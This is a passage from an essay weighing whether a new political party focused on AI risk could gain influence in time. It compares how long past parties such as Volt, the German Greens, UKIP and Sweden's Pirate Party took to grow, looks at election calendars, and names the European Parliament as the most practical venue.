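Many people who want an AI party also think there is very little time. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that a catastrophe may be only a few years away. Venzon's *We Need an Avantgarde to Defend the Future* says the most important choices will be over within a year, but leaves open how and when its ideas should become "a concrete political offer". Building a party can take years. Volt Europa, which rose quickly for a new party, was founded in 2017, won one seat in the European Parliament in 2019 and entered the Dutch parliament in 2021. The German Greens took about two decades to reach national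 government.

The electoral calendar is just as much of a problem. An American party could run for president in November 2028, but the winner won't take office until the following January. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, and the next European Parliament election is due in June 2029. If the crucial decisions are made before then, a new party could influence them only by threatening to take votes from existing parties. UKIP influenced the Conservatives this way, but it took almost twenty years.

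Kuperman replies, fairly, that nobody knows how fast AI will develop, and that shortages of chips, money or energy could slow it down. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the important decisions will come after 2035 could reasonably put some money into a party that needs ten years, but should probably put more into briefing legislators, which can produce a bill within two years and is still useful if AI takes longer. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of Sapiens First, who thinks superintelligence is extremely near, makes the case for a cross-party movement.

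It might also be worth having a small party in place before an AI accident. Sweden's Pirate Party could sign up thousands of people on the day of the Pirate Bay verdict because it already existed. After an AI disaster, voters would look for somebody who had warned them. But the established parties would be looking for a policy at the same time, and 70 British legislators have already endorsed one.

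How easily a party could start in a country is a poor guide to how much good it would do there. The United States has many of the leading AI companies but some of the worst rules for small parties, while a Dutch party could enter parliament with far fewer votes but would have no say over an American laboratory. The European Parliament is the best compromise, because small parties can get in and EU law applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. Winning 4% of the German vote would bring a party four of the roughly 720 seats. It could then draft reports and amendments, as the Pirates did, but it couldn't stop a company from training a model in the United States.
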